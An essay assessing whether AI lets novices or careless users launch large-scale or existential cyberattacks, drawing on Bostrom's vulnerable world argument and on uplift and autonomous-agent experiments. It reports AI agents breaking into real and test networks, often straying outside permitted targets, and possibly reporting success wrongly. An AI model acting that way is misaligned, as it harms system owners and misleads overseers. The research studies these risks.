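# Large-scale and existential risks from unskilled or reckless use of AI in cyberattacks

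## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computers or networks to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. Serious attacks used to take long practice, which limited the number of people who could carry them out. AI models that write code, find flaws in software and operate other programs have loosened this limit. In June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" (*Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, published by the US National Security Agency, 2026). A much stronger claim, which builds on this one, is that unskilled or careless people with AI could set off automated attacks on a very large scale, with software carrying out most of the attack without a person directing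 each step, and that in the extreme such an attack could end in human extinction or something equally final.

### How attackers came to need less skill

In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who retold the episode in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), thinks the boast was partly real and partly bravado. It rested on knowledge that few people had. Hackers like them looked down on "script kiddies", who ran attack programs that other people had written and often understood neither the programs nor the machines they attacked.

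The supply of such programs grew quickly. *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) came from the CERT Coordination Center, which the US defence research agency founded after the Morris worm of 1988, the internet's first major security incident. It reported that attacks had become more sophisticated while the average attacker's technical knowledge had fallen. Lipson attributed this to experts routinely packing their methods into toolkits that a novice could run with a click. A novice here is someone without the training or experience to carry out the attack unaided.

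Lipson also described how a single flaw spreads among attackers. An expert discovers it and breaks into a few systems. Crude tools then circulate, and novices pick them up. Later somebody automates the tools and the number of incidents peaks, before warnings and patches bring it down. On this account, most incidents come late and are carried out by people who did not discover the flaw. Experts remained the main users of zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them or has a fix.

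It is hard to say how much the toolkits added. The incidents that CERT handled rose from 6 in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but the internet had also grown to roughly 150 million machines by then, and the counts do not separate the effect of the toolkits from the effect of that growth. The division of labour persisted a decade later. *The Social Dynamics of Hacking*, a 2012 study, described hacker communities as a pyramid in which a middle tier often bought tools from the few most proficient people and a bottom tier depended entirely on the ingenuity of others.

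Schneier calls this a gap between skill, which is what a person knows how to do, and ability, which is what that person can get done. For most of history the two were the same. Computers separated them, and AI is widening the gap faster. AI also differs in kind from earlier hacking tools. A script does what its author wrote and fails when the target is not as the author expected. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, can look at what it has found and try something else.

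Schneier also argues that the long process of acquiring a dangerous skill instils a code of ethics. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. People who gain the ability without the training don't acquire that code. A reader commenting under the essay suggested instead that long training weeds out people who cannot control their impulses, and that teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous. Neither mechanism works once the training is unnecessary. But the argument is an analogy unsupported by figures, and it fits medicine better than hacking, which many people have learned without a licence, a teacher or a professional body.

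Another reader made the sharper objection that a vast increase in script kiddies does not matter, because a defence that keeps out one of them keeps out all of them. That seems right for one well-maintained system whose attackers all use the same tool. It is less reassuring across millions of systems, many of them unpatched, because more attackers will try more of those systems.

### Three kinds of user

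Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person can do a task with AI than without it. The importance of uplift depends on who gets it.

A malicious novice wants to do damage or make money but lacks the skill to do it alone. One example is a dismissed employee with no technical training who uses an AI agent to attack their former employer's network.

A reckless user means no serious harm but runs a capable system without due care for what it may do to others. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026, when AI models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic broke into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these break-ins required no sophisticated techniques, and that one method was reusing exposed login details. The people running the tests worked in or around the industry,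 and a hobbyist would presumably take fewer precautions.

Experts could already carry out cyberattacks without AI, and they use it to carry out more of them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

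The claim is about novices and careless hobbyists, but evidence about AI in cyberattacks is often about experts or doesn't identify the user. Threat actors, the people, groups or states behind attacks, range from bored teenagers to intelligence services, and a report that "attackers are using AI" could refer to any mixture of them. Schneier concedes that all the current models do better when skilled people use them. Experts may well gain more from AI than novices do, but it is the help AI gives novices that increases the number of possible attackers.

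### A ladder of severity

"Large-scale" is vague, so it helps to define levels of severity. Two British schemes supply the lower levels. *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (NCSC, 2023) sets out the six categories used by the NCSC and UK law enforcement. Category 6 covers an attack on one individual. Category 1 is a national cyber emergency: sustained disruption of essential services, or harm to national security, that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body, rates attacks by the number of victims and the financial loss. According to IT Brew (2025), its top category requires more than 136,000 organisations to have each lost at least £1,000 in Britain, and a total loss above £5 billion.

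Philosophers and risk researchers have proposed measures for the most severe levels of harm. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, following the definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012).

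| Rung | Rough measure | Where the record stands |
|---|---|---|
| Single breach | One person or organisation; recovery in days to months | Common |
| Mass attack | Thousands of victims or more from one campaign; at the top of the British scale, over 136,000 organisations and £5 billion | Has happened repeatedly, mostly below the top of that scale |
| National emergency | One country's essential services down for a sustained period, with deaths or severe economic or social consequences | None in Britain in the year to August 2025 |
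| Global catastrophe | About 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage; humanity could recover | No cyberattack has come near it |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a loss from which humanity never recovers | Without precedent from any cause |

The lower rungs overlap, because a single breach of the right company can do more damage than a nuisance attack on thousands of small ones. When criminals broke into Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025, the attack halted production for weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre put it in category three of five, as Leiserson (2025) recounts in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*.

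The financial threshold for the worst category of attack on the British scale is £5 billion, or a little under $7 billion at late-2026 exchange rates. The threshold for a global catastrophe is about 1,500 times that. Incidents become much rarer as severity rises. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC helped with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025. Of these, 204 fell into the top three categories, up from 89 the year before. Eighteen reached Category 2, and none reached Category 1.

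Catastrophes on the top rung are larger than those on the rung below, but the more important difference is that recovery is impossible. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a greater difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys everything that might have come afterwards. Bostrom adds that even if civilisation collapsed completely, say after a nuclear war, one might expect people to rebuild it eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not.

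### Three links

With the rungs in place, the claim comes apart into three links, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Ability: AI gives many more people the ability to carry out a serious attack.
2. Scale: some of those people attack at large scale, on purpose or by accident.
3. Catastrophe: a large-scale attack becomes an existential catastrophe.

The ability link has the strongest support. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), though no security team was watching the network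 and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

The testers had also switched off the safeguards that restrict cyberattack work in the public versions. A novice would need a model without those safeguards, and the most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's supervision. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. This finding falls short of Schneier's claim that smaller open models, especially in groups, are already just as good as the best closed ones. Still, a gap of that size delays access without doing much to prevent it. If the gap also holds for harder networks, which nobody has shown, a model capable of something close to the December result would be free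 to download in the first half of 2027.

None of this settles the scale link, as the autumn of 2026 showed. Early in November, British officials pointed to a large number of newly discovered software flaws. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks using such flaws.

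Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The two reports need not conflict, since attackers can switch to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The later report is real evidence that people are using the new ability, but weak evidence about novices, because experienced criminals saving time could account for the whole rise. The agency added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to".

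The risk also depends on attackers' motives. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, though it is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Existing criminals mostly want money, and they couldn't collect ransoms in a collapsed economy. This is some reassurance about current attackers, but less about people who become capable of attacks through AI, because nobody has surveyed their goals. It is no reassurance about accidents. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technologies could make the devastation of civilisation very likely under anything like present government, depends on the goals of a similarly unsurveyed minority.

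The catastrophe link is a separate question about power grids, food, weapons and the capacity of societies to repair themselves, so counting attacks does not answer it. A campaign against 136,000 organisations would prove the scale link, but the £5 billion loss, the $10 trillion loss and the unrecoverable one would each still need their own evidence. Showing that some cyberattack could be ruinous also does little to support the claim if only a government could mount it. For the claim to hold, a novice with AI, or a careless user, must be able to start an attack that ruins civilisation.

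The probability of existential catastrophe by this route is the product of three probabilities: that AI spreads the ability to carry out attacks, that a large-scale attack happens given that spread, and that such an attack proves existential. The product cannot be larger than the smallest of the three. Better test results push the first probability towards one but do not change the other two. A sceptic's argument that no cyberattack could end civilisation, even if sound, lowers only the third and does not make a mass attack or a national emergency less likely.

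How small the product can be before the claim stops mattering depends partly on values. Bostrom argues that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice, and that a risk isn't negligible just because nobody can quantify it. A reader can accept both points and still ask for a worked-out path from the attack to the permanent loss, because without one, "could" in the claim means only that nobody has ruled it out.

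## The argument that more capable people means more chances of disaster

The usual argument that disaster becomes likely when more people can attack is not specific to computers. Bostrom gives the fullest version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Most of his real-world concerns are about biology, and he mentions malicious hackers only in a footnote, but the argument also applies to AI-assisted attacks and has the same weak points there.

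### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put back a ball it has drawn. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black one yet because of luck rather than careful policy.

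Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons today and, as far as anyone knows, nobody other than a state has ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Secrecy would have failed because any inventive student could have rediscovered the method, and so would confiscating the materials, since they are everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists, people with grudges and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed one city after another.

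Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. Technology goes on developing, and some invention eventually makes mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. Very many people can get hold of that invention.
3. A few of them will want to use it, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".
4. States cannot reliably stop individuals before they act.

If all four hold, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless states acquire far stronger powers of prevention. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

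Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, far more than the 10 million deaths that mark a global catastrophe, but it is not extinction. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe and sets it aside. So a reader could accept the whole argument without having reason to expect a loss from which humanity never recovers.

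The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each use has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would escape destruction if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could spend that year producing a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single success would be enough. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, ending civilisation would take hundreds of people, each destroying a city, though they would not have to coordinate. Cyberattacks are easy to attempt, but Bostrom calls them "dramatically less destructive" than nuclear attacks in a footnote on hackers. To count as a black ball, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, they would have to become far more damaging, or so numerous that societies could not repair the damage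 in time.

### When a thousand people become a million

The arithmetic behind the argument is short. Suppose N people can each cause a disaster, and each has the same independent chance p of doing so in a given year. One person causes no disaster with probability 1 − p, and all N cause none with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 0.1% with a thousand capable people, 9.5% with a hundred thousand, and 63% with a million. The risk rises even though no individual has become more dangerous. When p is small, that risk depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of disasters a year.

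*Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* reports a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Taken literally, this means the number of people above the threshold grows very fast, because IQ scores follow a bell curve. A fall from 145 to 130, which would take 22 and a half years, raises that number from about 11 million to nearly 190 million. But nuclear weapons have stayed rare mainly because fissile material is hard to get, and intelligence does not supply it.

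The weak spot in the calculation is that it treats p as constant. p is the chance that a capable person tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If one person in 10,000 tries in a given year and one attempt in 100 succeeds, p is again one in a million. Suppose a thousand experts keep those rates and 999,000 newcomers join them.

| Newcomers compared with the experts | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
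|---|---|
| As likely to try and as likely to succeed | 63% |
| As likely to try, half as likely to succeed | 39% |
| As likely to try, a hundredth as likely to succeed | 1.1% |
| A tenth as likely to try, a hundredth as likely to succeed | 0.2% |

These rates are invented, but they show how much the total depends on the newcomers. If the average p falls in proportion as N grows, the total stays the same. Adding people can never reduce the total, which would fall only if the experts also failed more often, as they would if defences improved against everyone. Besides adding newcomers, a better AI model can raise the success rate of every user, including experts.

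Bostrom uses "one in a million" for a different quantity, the share of people who belong to the residual. He thinks it plausible that the share is higher than that and that no punishment would deter these people. In a world of 8.2 billion, that would be over 8,000 people, and civilisation would not endure if each destroyed a city. He cites no data for the figure.

He also argues that shrinking the residual would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon would be, so he treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could use it to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that assumption, halving the residual cuts the risk by only 5% or 10%, because it helps only if the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation lies between half the residual and all of it. That band covers 0.3 of an order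 of magnitude, out of a range of perhaps three to six. By the same reasoning, AI that doubled the number of capable attackers would add little to the risk of devastation, but AI that multiplied it by a thousand could add a great deal.

### Disasters that nobody wants

Careless people fall outside the apocalyptic residual and greatly outnumber it. The astronomer Martin Rees included both deliberate and accidental harm in the subtitle of his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, which lists "terror, error, and environmental disaster". In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) gives error the most weight. He points out that hardly anyone would prefer to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue their goals. He expects that the people responsible for an extinction would be surprised by what they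 had done.

The chance of an accidental disaster depends on how many times people run a risky system, and one hobbyist can run it many times. It also depends on how likely each run is to end in disaster, but not on how likely anyone is to set out to cause harm.

Bostrom has a category for inventions that devastate civilisation without anyone intending harm, and he uses the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to show how this could happen. American scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Those scientists were specialists, whereas someone who releases an AI agent onto a network may not have calculated the effects at all. Yudkowsky (2006) thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it.

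The more people who can take a harmful action, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake, even if they are all thoughtful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. Those who underestimate its value do nothing, so the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the same problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

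One of their historical cases is the spread of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

The earlier formula also applies when people cause harm through misjudgement rather than malice. Let V be the true value of the action, negative if it does harm. Each person perceives V plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of those errors. The chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N people does is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the errors, a single person gets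 it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

More harmful actions require bigger mistakes, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who makes one. If the harm is five times the standard error of people's estimates, one person would misjudge it as a benefit about once in 3.5 million cases. If a million people decide separately, at least one goes ahead about a quarter of the time. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, and nobody has measured how often people make errors so large. It also assumes that errors are independent, but people who have read the same mistaken safety assessment will tend to make the same error.

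Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each person should be. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each member of a pair should act only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold is 1, and it keeps rising with the size of the group. People can vote on whether to act if they are able to communicate. Otherwise, each can act only if they believe a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues call the general rule a principle of conformity.

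A careless user makes no such correction, and few of the millions who might download the same tool would know how many others face the same choice. The same problem applies to publishing a powerful open-weight model. If several developers could release one, the most optimistic of them decides whether it gets released, and nobody can recall the files afterwards.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a good objection to their own principle, which is that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among officials with his clearance, he would presumably have concluded that he should not leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a concession that history does not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks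 better than failed ones, and that earlier societies were perhaps so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. This seems fair, but it leaves the general rule in some doubt. The objection is much weaker against reckless use of AI, where one hobbyist's unattended agent brings little benefit and strangers suffer most of the harm.

### Whether the premises hold

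No known technology lets one person destroy civilisation. Nielsen (2023), in notes on the hypothesis, calls technologies that would do so "recipes for ruin", meaning that they would be simple to follow and hard to govern. Whether a cyberattack could be such a recipe depends on what it can do to power, food and weapons, and uncertainty about this greatly affects the estimated chance of disaster.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that no individual could cause the disaster with any available tool. In the remaining 1%, each capable person has a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of causing it. The average p is still one in a million, and with a thousand people the yearly chance is still about 0.1%. But with a million people it is now 1% instead of 63%, because the disaster is either possible for all of them or for none. Adding more people cannot raise the risk above the probability that the disaster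 is possible at all.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that destruction is getting easier. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything else. Britain's count of serious cyber incidents is rising, but it does not isolate small groups, since it includes attacks by everyone from criminals to states. Tests on simulated networks show that breaking in has become cheap, but they do not measure damage. A defender of Bostrom could answer that nuclear weapons that were easy to make would not have produced a trend either, because the danger would have arrived in a single step. That is right, but it also makes the hypothesis very hard to check against the past.

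In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. He argues that technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which and find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to a mechanic who has not memorised every part of a car but knows what groups of parts do and which tend to fail. Bostrom had already partly conceded the point by suggesting that some balls might have a texture that hints at their colour, and that elastic bands might pull some balls out after others. Such clues would help people delay a dangerous invention or build protection against it first, but the invention would still be possible.

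The simple formula also multiplies the chance of trying by the chance of succeeding as if the two were unrelated. If long training weeds out or reforms dangerous people, as Schneier and one of his readers suggest, those who skip it will be more likely to try than the experts were. People who are more likely to try could also be less likely to succeed, because a deluded or impulsive person is likely to be bad at carrying out a long plan. An AI agent that does the planning would weaken that protection.

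Willingness also falls as the harm grows. Bostrom says far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon than engage in malicious hacking, though he suspects the motives overlap. He names Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. They are evidence that the motive exists, but two organisations are too few to establish a rate of one in a million. Ćirković thinks the rate is not fixed, because totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of the residual. His leading example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist invites an alien invasion years after Red Guards beat her father to death. The hypothesis is interesting, but no measurements support it yet.

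Real attempts would probably come in clusters. Bostrom expects imitators once a first attack has shown what is possible. Attackers using the same model would also share its blind spots, so one repair might stop them all, or one overlooked flaw might let them all in. For a given average number of disasters, clustering makes both quiet years and very bad years more common. This lowers the risk to civilisation if one successful attack is enough to ruin it, but can raise the risk if ruin takes hundreds of successes, as with the easy bomb.

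Hundreds of successful attacks add up only if the damage lasts. Most companies recover from a cyberattack within days or months, whereas a bombed city stays in ruins for years. Defenders can also use the new technology. Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable, and he suspects that protection against nuclear weapons may never become so. The prospects for software seem better, because its owner can repair a flaw, and an AI model that could find the flaw for an attacker could find it for the owner first. Such repairs lower the success rate of both experts and newcomers. Whether owners make them quickly enough is an empirical question.

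### Watching everyone

Bostrom's remedy is for the police to stop nearly every attacker beforehand, because deterrence fails if a single attack could be ruinous and some attackers do not care about punishment. He describes what this might look like in a "High-tech Panopticon", where everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Because some states might refuse to take part, he adds a global authority strong enough to compel them.

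Bostrom does not recommend building the surveillance network, and he offers no overall judgement on it. He lists several dangers: despots could use it against rebels, people might become afraid to say anything unusual, and a world government that came under bad leadership might stay in power forever. He calls a system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". He argues for considering one anyway, mainly because a surveillance network takes years to build and the warning before a disaster might be days. He also suggests that a system designed in calm times, which several independent parties would have to approve before anyone could use it, might be safer than one that a frightened government builds in a hurry.

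Hanson worries that very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes are a poor guide to policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Ćirković argues that surveillance, even if well intentioned, could radicalise people and so enlarge the residual, the group it exists to catch. On Bostrom's own assumptions, this should not matter much if the surveillance stops almost everybody, because if halving the residual removes only 5% or 10% of the risk, doubling it adds a similarly small amount. A system that misses many people could leave the world with more would-be attackers and little extra protection.

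The panopticon would also be poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks. Bostrom says that encryption would not be an obstacle, since the authorities could see people's screens and everything they type. But an AI agent can work for hours on a distant server with nobody typing or watching. Officers might catch a malicious user giving the first instruction, but a reckless user would look innocent even then, because they intend no harm.

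Bostrom also makes milder proposals. A dangerous technology might be difficult to use at first, and screening the specialists who can use it could allow time to put other protections in place. The nearest equivalent for AI is to restrict access to the most capable models. Bostrom imagines that the period when only specialists can use a technology could last several years. For cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models suggests a period of months.

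## Experiments with novices and with AI agents working alone

When more people become able to attack, the added risk depends on how often the newcomers succeed. Researchers can test this more easily than motives. They either give people a practice attack, some with AI and some without, and count how many finish, or they have the AI carry out the attack alone. RAND, an American research institute, published one experiment of each kind in mid-2026. Both used the same challenges, and at first sight their results contradict each other.

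### A trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The design resembles that of earlier biology trials with novices. The 157 participants, of varying skill, attempted capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in which people or AI systems break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. Half could use leading AI models of 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

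The challenges formed three chains, each representing a complete attack, and participants had eight hours. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

These effects were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. A trial of this size can detect only large effects. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −2 to +38 percentage points. That range includes both no benefit and a very large one. The difference between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, and RAND describes it as limited evidence.

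The trial does not show that AI failed to help novices, but it gives firmer evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable ordinary people to complete a difficult attack in a working day. Even a trial this small would have revealed it if AI had helped most novices complete the harder chains.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance at every step. They think AI gave beginners some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. The motivation could matter a great deal outside the laboratory. Execution uplift only makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but onboarding uplift might also make people more likely to try, because early progress gives them a reason to continue. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. However,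 its participants had already agreed to attempt the challenges, so the trial could not measure whether a chatbot makes curious people more likely to attempt an attack.

AI may also have saved time. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, their times would raise the AI group's average, and the comparison would understate how much AI speeds up any one novice.

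The models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had access to them. Of those participants, 40% had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down. The other half used AI for practice break-ins without any refusals. RAND therefore measured uplift from models with their public safeguards in place. People using models without safeguards would presumably have done somewhat better.

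### The same challenges, with the AI doing the work

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the challenges with an AI agent instead of people. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with two models publicly available in April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the computing for the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it plain instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and otherwise stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

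The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. A novice using a chatbot still has to understand its advice, carry it out, interpret the output and decide what to do next, and can fail at any of these steps even when all the advice is correct. An agent does the whole sequence itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less.

The difference grows with the length of the attack. Someone with an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack would finish only 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). At 98% per step, they would finish 82% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show how AI could noticeably improve a person's performance on single steps while hardly changing the number of completed attacks, and how a further improvement could then make completion routine.

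The models had also improved since 2025. RAND's retest changed both the model and the way of using it, so it cannot separate their effects. A 2026 chatbot that only gave advice might have helped novices more than the 2025 chatbots did, and a 2025 agent might have solved some of the challenges alone.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, but RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves and could recognise a frozen process. A novice might not recognise one, or might believe an agent that wrongly reported success. In one case a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money, so at least one result may overstate the agent's ability. A randomised trial that gave agents to novices would test the conclusion directly.

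If the conclusion is right, then when an agent completes a task nearly every time, everyone who can start the task gets the same result. The uplift for a novice who would otherwise have failed is close to 100 percentage points, while an expert who would have succeeded anyway only saves time.

### Whether AI levels skill or rewards it

RAND's estimates of 18 and 5 points may reflect "skill-levelling", an effect seen in other studies, in which AI helps the least skilled people most. Results from a large hacking competition seem to show the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, analysed a three-day contest with 36 challenges and 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the others in the same time,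 and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Low-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

Elite teams gained a great deal of speed from AI, so by that measure AI rewards skill, but in the same contest their advantage in solving challenges at all was smaller than that of the field as a whole. Across all active participants, the solve rate of AI-assisted teams was 3.2 times that of human-only teams. In the top 5%, it was only 1.7 times as high.

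The teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, which weakens both measures, because those that set up agents may have been keener or more skilled from the start. Ranking the teams by their results adds another bias, since a mediocre team can finish near the top if its agent works well or near the bottom if its agent gets stuck. AI would then look helpful at the top and harmful at the bottom even if, on average, it helped teams of every skill level equally.

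Yu, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Beyond Automation* (November 2026) by assigning AI at random. They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network and report its weaknesses. They matched the participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours with an identical copy of the network. Experts then checked the reported weaknesses and scored them by severity.

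| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a difference too consistent to attribute to chance. The computing cost about 5% of the $150 that each participant received. The median score with AI was more than four times the median without it, but the highest score came from someone working without AI. AI therefore seems to have helped weaker participants more than stronger ones, although a single top performer is weak evidence about experts in general. The participants were also noticeably more skilled than RAND's novices, since all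 40, including the 20 without AI, gained a foothold in the outer part of the network.

Working alone, the agent outscored the average participant in both groups but never reached the internal network, because it kept working on one application that led no further. When their agents stalled, several participants told them to look elsewhere, and some of those agents then reached the internal network. One participant accepted the agent's assessment that no opportunities remained, and stopped. Human judgement about where to look next helped a lot on this network, and such judgement comes with experience.

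People using the same AI also tended to take the same route. Of the 13 who got inside with AI, 12 entered through the same application. Two people without AI broke in by a route on which none of the AI-assisted participants succeeded. A defender could have stopped most of the AI-assisted group by securing the application those 12 had used, at least until they tried something else.

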